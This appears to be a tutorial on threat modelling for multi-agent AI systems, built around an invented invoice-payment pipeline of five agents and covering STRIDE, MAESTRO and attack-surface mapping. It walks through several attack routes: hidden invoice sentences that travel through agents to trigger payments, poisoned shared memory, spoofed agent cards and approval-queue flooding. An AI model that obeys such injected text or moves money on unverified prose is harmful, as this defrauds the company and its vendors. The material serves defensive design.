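# Threat modelling for systems of interacting AI agents: attack surfaces, attack scenarios and training exercises

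## What is a threat model, and what changes when AI agents interact?

Threat modelling is a structured search for what can go wrong in a system, done while the design can still change. Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work from about 1999, and teams now apply the practice to anything from a phone app to a business process. The result is a threat model. The *Threat Modeling Project*, a set of guides from the software security foundation OWASP, defines this as a structured representation of all the information that affects an application's security.

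Four questions organise most current work. A group of fifteen practitioners published them in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*:

- "What are we working on?" The team describes the system.
- "What can go wrong?" The team searches that description for threats.
- "What are we going to do about it?" The team chooses a response to each threat.
- "Did we do a good enough job?" The team checks both the search and the responses.

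The wording is older than the manifesto. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates it to repeated drafts between 2006 and 2014 and defends it almost word by word. In "What are we working on?", he prefers "working on" to "building" because a team can still change what it is working on, whereas finished software is hard to change. A team usually answers this question with a drawing, often a data flow diagram, which shows programs and data stores as shapes and the movement of data as arrows. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that a finance manager can answer it as well as an engineer. Checklists such as STRIDE and methods such as MAESTRO add structure to the search for problems. "What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers for each problem: mitigate it with a control, eliminate it by changing the feature, accept it,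 or transfer it, for instance to an insurer.

Shostack's last question is "Did we do a good job?", without the manifesto's "enough". He grants that the manifesto's version suits organisations that are just starting, but thinks it distracts from whether the work improves over the years.

According to OWASP, a threat model usually has five parts: a description of the system, assumptions that someone can check or challenge later, the threats, an action for each threat, and a way to validate the model and verify that the actions worked. Teams tend to neglect the assumptions, which matter a good deal when the system includes AI agents. For example, most people would never think to write down their assumption that the software that reads their invoices will not obey instructions written in an invoice.

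### The invoice system

An invented company uses five AI agents to pay its suppliers (vendors). An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a mailbox search. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) also includes memory, either for one session or long-term, among an agent's usual abilities.

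| Agent | What it receives | What it can reach | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Vendors' invoices | The invoice mailbox and shared memory | Reports invoice details and writes notes about vendors |
| Checker | Invoice details | Vendor records and shared memory | Reports whether the details match |
| Payer | Payment tasks | The bank's payment service | Issues payments |
| Messenger | Messages to send | Outgoing email | Emails vendors |
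| Orchestrator | Reports from the other four agents | The other four agents | Divides the work and assigns the parts |

Suppose a vendor emails an invoice for $4,000. Reader extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the bank account, and reports them to Orchestrator. If the email contains something worth keeping, such as the name of a new contact, Reader also writes a note about the vendor. Orchestrator passes the invoice details to Checker, which compares them with the company's vendor records and reads any notes on that vendor. When Checker reports a match, Orchestrator tells Payer to make the payment and Messenger to send a confirmation email. An invoice for $14,000 follows the same route, but a person must approve the payment because it is above $10,000.

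Drawn as a diagram, this system is a star with Orchestrator in the middle. One line connects Orchestrator to each of the other agents, because they exchange messages only with it. A box for the notes goes between Reader and Checker, with an arrow from Reader to the box and another from the box to Checker. This is the only route from one agent to another that bypasses Orchestrator. The human approver goes on the line between Payer and the bank.

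In the drawing, the agent named Orchestrator is an example of an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The box of notes is a shared memory, which is stored text or data that one agent writes and another later reads. The five agents form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents that exchange messages, share memory or delegate tasks to one another. They would count as five agents even if they all ran on the same language model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if its participants are separately addressable and the output of one can affect another.

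The agents in the example use two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to tools and data, links Payer to the bank's payment service. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other and carries Orchestrator's task to Checker. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using both in one application. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says more than 150 organisations support it. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory or tools. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents a company whose agent delegates work to another firm's agent from seeing through the protocol how that work is done.

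A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* gives the example of the line between the public internet and a private network. It advises that calls across such a line often need authentication and authorisation, and that the data may need validation. In the invoice system, one trust boundary runs between a vendor's email and Reader. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system or take something out. In this system it includes the invoice mailbox, where anyone who knows the address can send text, and Messenger's outgoing email, which could leak information about other vendors.

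### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

OWASP defines a threat as a potential or actual undesirable event, whether malicious or incidental. By this definition, the company's money reaching an account that isn't the vendor's is a threat, even if the cause is a misread digit. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the event happen. For example, Checker might accept a new bank account because a note mentions it. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit the weakness, such as sending a false invoice with a false account number. Risk combines how likely the event is with how much harm it would do. Payments of $10,000 or less need no approval, so the approval rule limits the loss on each unseen payment but not the number of those payments.

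Teams can spend hours on these distinctions, and Shostack keeps his question loose partly to prevent that. The distinctions become useful when someone has to act. In this case, the company can remove the vulnerability in Checker even though it cannot remove the threat of theft.

Prompt injection is one of two weaknesses that come up constantly with agents. It occurs when a model treats text as an instruction although the text's source has no authority to instruct it. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.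 Hidden text in an invoice could similarly lead Reader to report that the vendor's new account needs no check.

If Payer then sends the money, it has become a confused deputy, a component that has more authority than the requester and is tricked into using it on the requester's behalf. The attacker, who could only send email, has moved money through Payer. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who induces an agent with permission to query a database to run queries that the attacker could not run directly.

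### Testing the differences against ordinary software

Long before language models, companies ran distributed software, in which programs on several machines cooperate by exchanging messages. Its engineers already had to deal with hostile input, unreliable behaviour, delegated authority and components that worked alone but failed in combination. Claims that agents change something therefore need a standard. Here, a difference is one of degree if the old remedies still work but the problem is more frequent or more damaging, and one of kind if the old remedies have no equivalent for agents.

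**Data as instruction.** Programs have mistaken data for instructions for decades. SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command, is nearly thirty years old, and David C traces cross-site scripting and the exploitation of buffer overflows to the same confusion. Because a database engine handles commands and values differently, a programmer can send them separately in a parameterised query, and no value can then run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It takes in one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can mark untrusted passages, try to detect attacks or train the model to give priority to its instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out.

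David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully solved. That is a forecast about an active field of research, but for now the difference is one of kind. The difference lies in the model, however, and the system around it can still contain firm barriers. For example, if ordinary code blocks every payment to an account missing from the vendor records, those payments stay blocked however Reader interprets an invoice.

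The problem is harder to contain when agents interact. An ordinary service that expects an amount from another service can reject anything that isn't a number. Agents often exchange prose, so Orchestrator's model has to interpret the text of Reader's report, which can still include a sentence from the invoice. Yang and colleagues find that messages between agents range from free text to fixed formats, so the designer has some choice in how agents communicate.

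A simple rule shows how much depends on that choice. David C takes it from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is clear for a single agent that reads email. In the invoice system, however, Reader processes the vendor's text, Orchestrator processes Reader's output, and Payer processes Orchestrator's. Taken strictly, the rule would reduce Payer's privileges to those of the vendor, and it could not pay any invoices. The team has to decide when a vendor's text has become harmless data, for instance once ordinary code has reduced it to a number and an invoice reference.

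Distributed software and generative AI can both behave differently from run to run, but the difference in degree is large enough to change what a test can prove. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine draws the contrast too sharply, arguing that older methods assumed deterministic software, whereas generative AI's results do not repeat across independent trials, so security teams can offer only statistical assurance. Distributed software also varies, because messages arrive in a different order or a machine fails at a bad moment, and some of its faults appear once in ten thousand runs. Its engineers can often remove such a fault by enforcing a set order of events. With a model, the variation lies in how it interprets the content, and a slight rewording can change the result.

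If an attacker sends *n* malicious invoices and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and a hundred invoices, that is about 63%. A team that tested the same invoice a hundred times and saw no success could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that *p* was below about 3%. Real attackers also rewrite invoices that fail, so their chance of success is higher than the formula gives.

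This variation also affects when to repeat the work. OWASP advises that the answers to "what can go wrong?" are unlikely to change if the architecture, data flows and data structures stay the same. A new version of the model behind Reader changes none of these, but it may change how Reader treats hidden text. A team that works with agents should therefore also repeat the work when the model version changes, as a careful team already does when an important software library changes.

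**Authority by delegation.** When a person authorises a program, which calls a second program, which calls a third, the system must settle who may do what, and on whose authority. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, call this question ancient and well studied in distributed systems, and good answers already exist. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard, issues a credential that records the chain of delegation. Capability tokens such as macaroons let each holder narrow the permission before passing it on, but never widen it. Dantuluri and Sundi argue that the new problem is that an attacker can commandeer the model exercising the authority. Their strict test is that an agent must be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker completely controls its output.

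Common agent software does not meet that standard by default. Dantuluri and Sundi examined four widely used frameworks against eight requirements, including permissions that can only narrow and access decisions made outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight, and MCP's authorisation rules met some in part. The evidence is uneven, since they ran a scenario only on LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of MCP. Both also work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem. They concede that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who build on them.

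The same paper gives evidence that the old remedies carry over. In 2,000 simulated delegations in an artificial environment, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed credentials. The result follows almost directly from the design, but it shows that the design can be built. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk from OWASP's agent security project, gives an example of what can happen without these remedies, through a mistake familiar to engineers of distributed systems. A high-privilege GitHub credential leaks into a lower-privilege orchestrating agent during a handoff, and an attacker then uses that agent to expose or delete a private repository.

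Delegation between agents thus differs mostly in degree from delegation between ordinary services. The remaining difference is that agents act on prose. Payer might hold a credential that allows only one payment of $4,000 to one account, but the money would still go to a thief if the account number came from the thief's email. An agent may also accept a sentence such as "the finance team has approved this" as permission, where an ordinary service would require a credential. Narrow authority limits the damage a deceived agent can do, but it cannot establish that the task was legitimate.

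**A system can be unsafe even when each agent does its job.** For example, an email announces a vendor's new bank account, and an invoice with the new account number follows. Reader accurately notes that the email announced a change. Checker finds that the account on the invoice differs from the vendor records but agrees with Reader's note, and reports a match. Orchestrator assigns the payment, and Payer pays $4,000. The email contained no hidden instruction, and each agent did its job, but none was assigned to check whether the vendor had sent the email.

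Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in attacks in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one with a privileged tool. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it, and the violation is visible only to someone who traces origin and authority across the whole run.

Ordinary software has this problem as well. One web service may display the last four digits of a customer's card, while another accepts those digits as proof of identity. Each choice is defensible alone, but a thief can get the digits from the first service and use them to impersonate the customer on the second. Failures that require a group of agents also have precedents. A classical guarantee for distributed systems, known as Byzantine fault tolerance, holds only while fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, so three malicious agents among seven are too many. Agents that share a model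 or a source of information may all be misled by the same text, just as identical copies of a conventional program share their bugs. The difference is again one of degree, but it is large, because agents combine steps that no programmer wrote down in advance, and because meaning can build up over several messages that look harmless one at a time.

Some failures in multi-agent systems are not caused by interaction. In their review, Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases. An inherited effect stays much the same when the connection between the agents is removed. An amplified effect can occur without the connection, but the connection makes it more likely, more widespread or longer lasting. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine. A structurally multi-agent effect, such as collusion, has no meaning for a single agent. An investigator can check for the first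 three by removing the connection and trying again. For example, the company could cut Checker off from the shared notes and resend the false invoice. If Checker now reports a mismatch, the notes were essential to the failure. If it still reports a match, Checker has a fault of its own, and redesigning the memory would not fix it. Interaction can also help. Yang and colleagues observe that an architecture may raise or lower risk depending on its models, roles and protocols.

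A team also has to decide how much of the system to examine at once. Yang and colleagues take the complete run across all agents as the unit of analysis. Shostack is wary of such a broad scope. He notes that some practitioners worry about "compositional threats" and adopt ever larger views of a system, until the team can act on little of the analysis. His warning is fair for a company with hundreds of services, but a separate review of each agent would have missed the false bank account. A workable compromise is to start from the actions that are hard to reverse and trace the data back through every agent that handled it. In the invoice system, those actions are Payer's payments and Messenger's emails. At each step back, the team can ask who vouched for the information and how they knew it was correct.

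## How do you map the attack surface of a multi-agent system?

An attack surface map records a system's components and everything that passes between them. It also marks where outsiders can write and what the company could lose. With such a map, which can be a drawing or a table, a team can search mechanically for routes from an outsider to the company's money, including routes that nobody would have guessed. The work has five steps:

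1. List the agents, with each one's model, tools, credentials and memory. OWASP would add the data sources that an agent searches and its "non-human identities", such as service accounts and API keys, which may have no login session for anyone to supervise. Payer's entry should include the largest payment that its bank credential permits. If that is far above $10,000, some other component has to enforce the approval rule.
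2. Draw every flow of data and of authority as an arrow. Data runs from the writer to the reader, and authority runs from whoever grants a permission to whoever uses it.
3. Mark the trust boundaries. An arrow crosses one if somebody who controlled its start should not thereby control its end.
4. Mark what outsiders can write to and what needs protection. Outsiders can also write indirectly, for instance through a supplier registration form that feeds the vendor records.
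5. Trace every path from what outsiders can write to what needs protection. Colour each component that an outsider can write to, then each component that receives something from a coloured one, and repeat until the colour stops spreading.

In security reviews, Schneider (2026, *Threat modeling agentic AI*) follows a similar order, sorting the components into five zones (inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and messages between agents), listing the entry points in each, and tracing concrete attacks across them. The zones are useful reminders because people who count a mailbox as an entry point may overlook a tool's response. Tracing depends on someone imagining the attack, whereas the colouring finds every route that the arrows allow but misses any route whose arrows nobody drew.

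### The map of the invoice system

| From | To | Data | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the address | Reader | Emails and invoices | None |
| Reader | Orchestrator | Invoice details | None |
| Reader | Vendor notes | Notes | None |
| Vendor notes | Checker | Notes | None |
| Vendor records | Checker | Names and bank accounts | Settle what counts as correct |
| Orchestrator | Reader and Checker | Tasks and invoice details | To do the task |
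| Checker | Orchestrator | Match or mismatch, with reasons | Clears an invoice for payment |
| Orchestrator | Payer | Vendor, amount and account | To pay |
| Payer | Bank | Payment orders | To move up to $10,000 |
| Payer | Human approver | Requests for larger payments | None |
| Human approver | Bank | Approvals | To release larger payments |
| Bank | Payer | Confirmations and errors | None |
| Orchestrator | Messenger | Text and recipient | To send the email |
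| Messenger | Vendors | Emails | None |
| Payer and Messenger | Orchestrator | Reports | None |

The last column helps locate the most important trust boundaries, where text that carries no authority can lead an agent to authorise an action. Checker reads notes that carry no authority and sends a report that clears an invoice for payment. Orchestrator reads Reader's account of an invoice and sends Payer an order to pay it.

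Suppose someone hides a sentence in an invoice. When the agents write to each other in prose, the sentence can reach Payer by following the arrows from the email to Reader, from Reader to Orchestrator, and from Orchestrator to Payer. To block this route, the company uses ordinary code to reject anything Reader sends to Orchestrator except a vendor number, an amount, a date and a bank account number. The code also rejects the vendor's name, because a name field can hold a sentence.

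The next table gives the fewest arrows the hidden sentence must cross to reach each component. The last column adds a second restriction, on Checker.

| Component | All messages in prose | Reader sends Orchestrator only fixed fields | Checker also sends only "match" or "mismatch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vendor notes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checker | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Orchestrator | 2 | 4 | Out of reach |
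| Payer | 3 | 5 | Out of reach |
| Messenger | 3 | 5 | Out of reach |

With the restriction on Reader, the sentence can still reach every component, but its route to Payer is longer. Reader can copy it into a vendor note, Checker can repeat it in the reasons for its report, and Orchestrator can pass it on. A team that looked only at messages would miss this route because the vendor note is stored in shared memory, not sent as a message. The sentence can reach Orchestrator unless Checker also loses the ability to send prose.

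Even then, the attacker can choose values. They can put a false account number in a permitted field and get it cleared for payment with a hidden sentence that persuades Checker to report a match. The team should therefore search once for prose, which can carry instructions, and once for values that an outsider chooses. In the search for values, Payer stays three arrows from the email whatever the message format, unless ordinary code takes the account number from the vendor records instead of the invoice.

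Another search, for leaks, starts at the company's data and ends wherever outsiders can read. One path runs from the vendor records through Checker, Orchestrator and Messenger to an outgoing email. Schneider advises teams to check whether any session has all three parts of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and the ability to send information out. Checker can access the vendor records and reads untrusted notes, but it cannot send email. Messenger can send email but cannot open the records. A check of each agent alone would pass both, although together they have all three parts.

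### Does the attack surface grow "combinatorially"?

*MAESTRO*, a playbook for the threat-modelling method of that name, contains the common claim that the attack surface of a multi-agent system "grows combinatorially, not linearly" with the number of components. The claim is easy to test if the map is a directed graph, a set of points with one-way arrows between them. The result depends on whether one counts the channels or the paths along them.

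If each of *n* agents can send messages to all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels. If one of the agents is an orchestrator and the others communicate only through it, there are 2(*n* − 1). Doubling the number of agents from five to ten multiplies the channels by 4.5 in the fully connected system and by 2.25 with an orchestrator. The number of channels grows quadratically in the first case and linearly in the second, so calling the growth "combinatorial" overstates it.

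The number of paths between two agents can grow very quickly as agents are added. In a fully connected system, a path can pass through any selection of the other agents in any order. With *n* agents in total, the number of paths that visit no agent twice is the sum of (*n* − 2)!/(*n* − 2 − *k*)! for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 2, where *k* is the number of agents in between. For five agents, that is 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16.

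| | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Channels, fully connected | 20 | 90 |
| Channels, with an orchestrator | 8 | 18 |
| Paths between two agents, fully connected | 16 | 109,601 |
| Paths between two agents other than the orchestrator | 1 | 1 |

The claim is therefore true of paths in a fully connected system, but not of channels. When all messages go through an orchestrator, it is true of neither. It also fits poorly with the usual meaning of "attack surface", which covers only points of entry and exit. If each new agent adds two such points, ten agents have twice as many as five.

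The 109,601 paths all use the same 90 channels, and the colouring method examines each channel at most once, so nobody needs to inspect every path. By a theorem that Karl Menger published in 1927, the fewest channels that a team must close to separate two agents equals the largest number of paths between them that share no channel. That number is *n* − 1 in a fully connected system, or nine for ten agents. With an orchestrator it is only one, but an attacker who misleads the orchestrator is one step from every other agent.

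The last row's count of one path leaves out paths that visit a component more than once, but an ordinary invoice passes through Orchestrator twice, once after Reader's report and once after Checker's. Including such paths would make the number unlimited, even in a small system, because messages can circulate indefinitely. It is therefore more useful to know whether a component can be reached than how many paths lead to it.

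Shared memory can undo the advantage of an orchestrator. Suppose ten agents, including an orchestrator, all read and write one common store. The store adds only 20 arrows to the 18 channels, but any agent can now pass text to any other without the orchestrator seeing it, so the system is in effect fully connected. The invoice system avoids most of the problem because only Reader writes vendor notes and only Checker reads them.

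Counting tools also understates the attack surface, because an agent can call them in sequence. Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that every tool multiplies the threat surface. A tenth tool adds one line to the inventory but raises the number of possible three-call sequences from 729 to 1,000. Some sequences do harm that no single call could do. In OWASP's example, an agent retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then includes it in a response visible to the user.

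### Surfaces that diagrams tend to omit

**Tool descriptions and results.** Most diagrams show the line between Payer and the bank as a payment order, but MCP also carries a good deal of text back to Payer. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, lets the model discover tools by itself and decide when to call them. To do so, the model reads tool descriptions written by whoever runs the server. The server's operator can therefore put text in front of Payer's model before Payer has called any tool.

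Tool results are also entry points, and they can include images, audio and links to more documents. Error messages are entry points too, because the specification recommends that the client show them to the model to help it correct a failed call. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the servers may also have the same name, so the client needs its own way to tell the tools apart. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The invoice system does not follow this advice for payments of $10,000 or less.

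The July 2026 version of MCP closed some openings for attackers and created others. Servers could previously send a client unsolicited requests. Now a server that needs more information must ask for it in its response to a call, and the client repeats the call with that information (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Akamai, which sells security services, welcomes the end of unsolicited prompts but warns that attackers could abuse interactive interfaces, long-running tasks and state that applications manage themselves.

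That last item matters when agents talk to each other. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that must remember something between calls gives the model a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the model repeats in later calls. A handle is ordinary text and can end up in a message to another agent or in shared memory. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It also covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit before any tool runs. A client may fetch web addresses that a malicious server supplies during login, some of which can point into the company's internal network. A server installed on the user's own machine may run with all the client's privileges.

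**Delegated credentials.** *MAESTRO* warns of "identity sprawl", since each agent may have its own service accounts, keys and tokens. On the map, each credential needs an arrow to everything it opens, including things the agent never uses. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that an MCP server has no built-in way to identify which user began a request. The bank's server can identify Payer as the caller but can't trace the request back to the stranger's email that started the chain. The authority arrow therefore starts at Payer while the data path starts outside the company, and the map shows this mismatch only if it includes both kinds of arrow.

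**Shared memory** should be a separate component on the map, with a record of who writes to it, who reads from it and how long entries last. A message usually affects the current task, but a note that Reader writes in March can mislead Checker in June. Shared memory can also let users affect each other without ever exchanging messages. OWASP describes a customer service application in which an attacker plants a false refund policy in shared memory and other agents then follow it.

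**Registries and discovery.** In A2A, an agent card is a file that lists an agent's skills, web address and login requirements. Orchestrator needs the address on Checker's card before it can send Checker a task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on this step. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the work goes to the attacker. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions, which enter the model's context when the client reads the card.

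Soon after Google published A2A, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) recommended signed cards and a trusted registry of agents. The protocol has since added signatures, but it still has no standard registry. A signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it, so the company must still decide whether to trust that holder. Cards can also leak information, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* relays advice to restrict access to cards that reveal internal addresses or sensitive capabilities.

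A2A's notifications are another entry point. For a long task, a client can register a web address where the other agent posts updates. Anyone who discovers the address can post to it, so the client has to check each update for a secret token. The protocol also allows the same update to arrive twice. If Orchestrator ordered a payment each time it received a "match" from Checker, a duplicate could make the company pay twice, even with no attacker involved.

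**The approval queue.** The human approver, usually drawn as a barrier, is also a component that reads text and acts on it. If Payer's model writes the summary of a $14,000 payment, a vendor's sentence can reach the approver along four arrows on the map. OWASP lists attacks that overwhelm human reviewers as a separate threat, so the map should record how many requests a person receives as well as what they contain.

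Outside agents can add to the queue through A2A. An agent that needs a credential or an approval can pause its task and ask its client, and if the client is also an agent, it can pass the request up the chain. A question from an outside agent could therefore reach the company's approver through several intermediaries. Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could otherwise read them.

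**Logs.** Logs can leak data and can also carry outside text to an agent. A log of full messages exposes vendors' bank details to everyone who can read it. MCP also lets a server request copies of certain tool arguments in web headers, where network equipment can read them, and the specification warns developers not to do this with passwords or personal data. If the company later adds an agent that reads logs to diagnose failures, text written by a vendor could influence how that agent uses its tools. Huang and Habler add that an attacker may alter or delete entries, so the team should mark who can write to the logs as well as who can read them.

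The company cannot draw the inside of an agent that belongs to another organisation, because A2A keeps an agent's memory and tools private. The cautious approach is to draw the agent as one box, assume that anything sent to it may end up anywhere, and treat every reply as text from an outsider. A contract or an audit may justify a milder assumption, which belongs in the threat model's list of assumptions.

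### Keeping the map up to date

An attack surface map records the routes an agent could take, so it stays valid whichever route the model chooses in a given run. If Payer has one tool and one credential, for example, its model can choose only within their limits. Leath and Huang argue that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic because the model decides at run time which of them to cross, but that decision affects only the route taken in that run. Mapping becomes difficult when an agent acquires tools or partners that were not there when the team drew the map.

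In MCP, a server's list of tools may change over time. It may also depend on the client's credential, so an engineer who takes the inventory with a personal login may see different tools from those Payer sees. A server can announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. Clients can also keep a copy of the list for a time that the server sets, according to the announcement of the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time, without the customer doing anything. A server on the company's own machine changes only with a software update, which someone could inspect first, though Schneider thinks few people do.

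When the available tools and partner agents can change, a team can keep its map accurate in two ways. It can approve a fixed list of tools and partners and have ordinary code block the rest. Or it can draw a single component called "any tool this server may offer" or "any agent in this catalogue" and assume an attacker controls it. If strangers can add agents to the catalogue, the whole catalogue counts as writable by outsiders.

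Software can produce part of the map from code. Leath and Huang describe TITO, their open-source scanner, which reads a code repository and lists its components, data flows and threats. They demonstrated it on a single agent with five tools, where it found 24 assets and 169 data flows in about three seconds. Few teams would draw that many flows by hand or want to review them all. Leath and Huang report no comparison with a map made by hand, so the demonstration doesn't show how many flows the scanner misses. They say it covers models, data and agent frameworks well, but that mapping infrastructure and outside agents requires evidence from the running system.

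For a changing system, the scanner's most useful feature may be that it can compare versions. It can run on each proposed code change and report only the threats that the change adds. For example, if a developer gave Messenger direct access to the vendor records, a scanner of this kind could flag the shorter path to outgoing email before the change took effect. The comparison would not catch a new tool on somebody else's server, because that changes no code in the repository.

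Logs can fill some of that gap, and recent versions of both protocols make this easier. MCP requests over the web now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can record who calls which tool without reading the contents. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the protocol also documents standard fields for a trace identifier, which lets monitoring software link calls from the same request. For A2A, Ghumare recommends recording the identifiers of each task and its conversation.

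A map built from logs can still be wrong in two ways. If an MCP server forwards a client's token to another service, which the protocol forbids, that service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong source, and the map gains a false arrow. Shared memory can also break the trace. The request in which Reader wrote a note has ended by the time Checker reads it, so the write and the read appear unrelated unless each note stores the identifier of the request that created it.

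Code shows what the system could do, while logs show only what it has done, and an attacker may well use a route that nobody has used before. It is worth comparing the two, because an arrow found only in the logs means the map drawn from code is incomplete, and one found only in the code may be a permission that nobody needs. For example, if Messenger can email any address but has only ever written to known vendors, the company can restrict it to those vendors and remove an exit from the map.

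## How do STRIDE and MAESTRO find threats, and what do they miss?

The attack surface map shows where an outsider can put something into a system and how far that input can travel. STRIDE and MAESTRO are two methods for working out what could go wrong at each point. STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft of six questions that a team asks about the parts of its system diagram. MAESTRO is a newer method made for AI agents. The team divides the system into seven layers, searches each layer for threats, and then looks for threats that cross between layers.

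### STRIDE on a diagram

The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Some of these make no sense for some parts of a diagram. A data flow, for example, cannot pretend to be somebody else. Teams that apply STRIDE to each element therefore use a chart like this one:

| Threat | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or program | Outside parties and programs |
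| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Programs, data flows and data stores |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Outside parties, programs and logs |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not see it | Programs, data flows and data stores |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system slow or unavailable | Programs, data flows and data stores |
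| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains authority that they should not have | Programs |

The map of the invoice system has five agents, seventeen data flows, two data stores (the vendor records and the vendor notes) and three outside parties (the people who exchange email with the company, the human approver and the bank), so the team has 5 × 6 + 17 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 93 questions to answer. Many take only seconds, and one defence often addresses several of them.

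One of the seventeen flows carries Reader's report on a $4,000 invoice to Orchestrator. Because it is a data flow, the team checks it only for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The team considers spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege when it examines the agents at either end.

| Threat | What could happen to Reader's report | A usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program sends a report in Reader's name | Reader signs its reports |
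| Tampering | Someone changes the account number on the way | The same signature |
| Repudiation | Payer pays the wrong account, and nobody can show which agent introduced the number | A log that the agents cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper reads the vendor's bank details | Encryption |
| Denial of service | A flood of false reports delays the real ones | A limit on messages |
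| Elevation of privilege | Reader sends a payment order instead of a report, and Orchestrator obeys | Code that accepts only reports from Reader |

Suppose the company adopts all six defences. A vendor's invoice arrives with a hidden sentence stating the finance team has already approved the new bank account. Reader copies the sentence into its report and signs it. The signature is valid, because Reader did write the report and nobody changed it afterwards. Orchestrator's model treats the sentence as true, skips the check and tells Payer to pay.

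This attack does fit STRIDE's elevation of privilege category, because the vendor's text has acquired Orchestrator's authority. But engineers usually find that threat by looking for a missing permission check, and none is missing here, since Reader is allowed to send reports and Orchestrator is allowed to order payments. The category therefore gives them little help in discovering the attack. STRIDE is more useful one arrow earlier, at the mailbox, where the team can use the spoofing category to ask how it knows that an email came from the vendor.

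*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same gap in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an AI agent shop and pay on a user's behalf. The user signs digital "mandates" that either approve one purchase or set limits within which the agent may later sign for itself. These signatures protect the transaction from then on, but not the product descriptions, tool results and messages between agents that shaped it beforehand. An attacker who manipulates that earlier material can get the wrong purchase into a valid mandate without forging a signature.

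Ten of the 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues list are of this semantic kind. The other 38 concern false signing authority, compromised software and directories, confused or reused transaction state, and gaps in the evidence. Although the analysis used MAESTRO, most of these 38 would look familiar to someone trained in STRIDE. A team using STRIDE on this system would therefore probably have found much of the list, but not the threats specific to language models.

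### Extensions of STRIDE

A team can fix the checklist by widening the old categories or by adding a new one. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) widens the old ones, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. The team maps the data flows and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on them, applies the six reinterpreted categories at each boundary, draws attack trees, and chooses defences by risk score. It then checks the threats with testing software such as Garak, which sends known jailbreaks to a model.

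Keeping STRIDE's six categories lets a company keep its forms and training courses, but each category now covers dissimilar things. Gaining administrator rights on a server and persuading a chatbot to ignore its rules both count as "elevation of privilege", though they have different causes and remedies. A team that hears the term may still think only of the server.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh category, the letter A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and the subversion of an agent's reasoning. For Reader's signed report, the team might ask whether any text in it could change what Orchestrator's model decides, which would lead them straight to the hidden sentence. Asking this once about each agent raises the number of questions only from 93 to 98, and it helps the team find the threat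 that the original six categories are most likely to miss.

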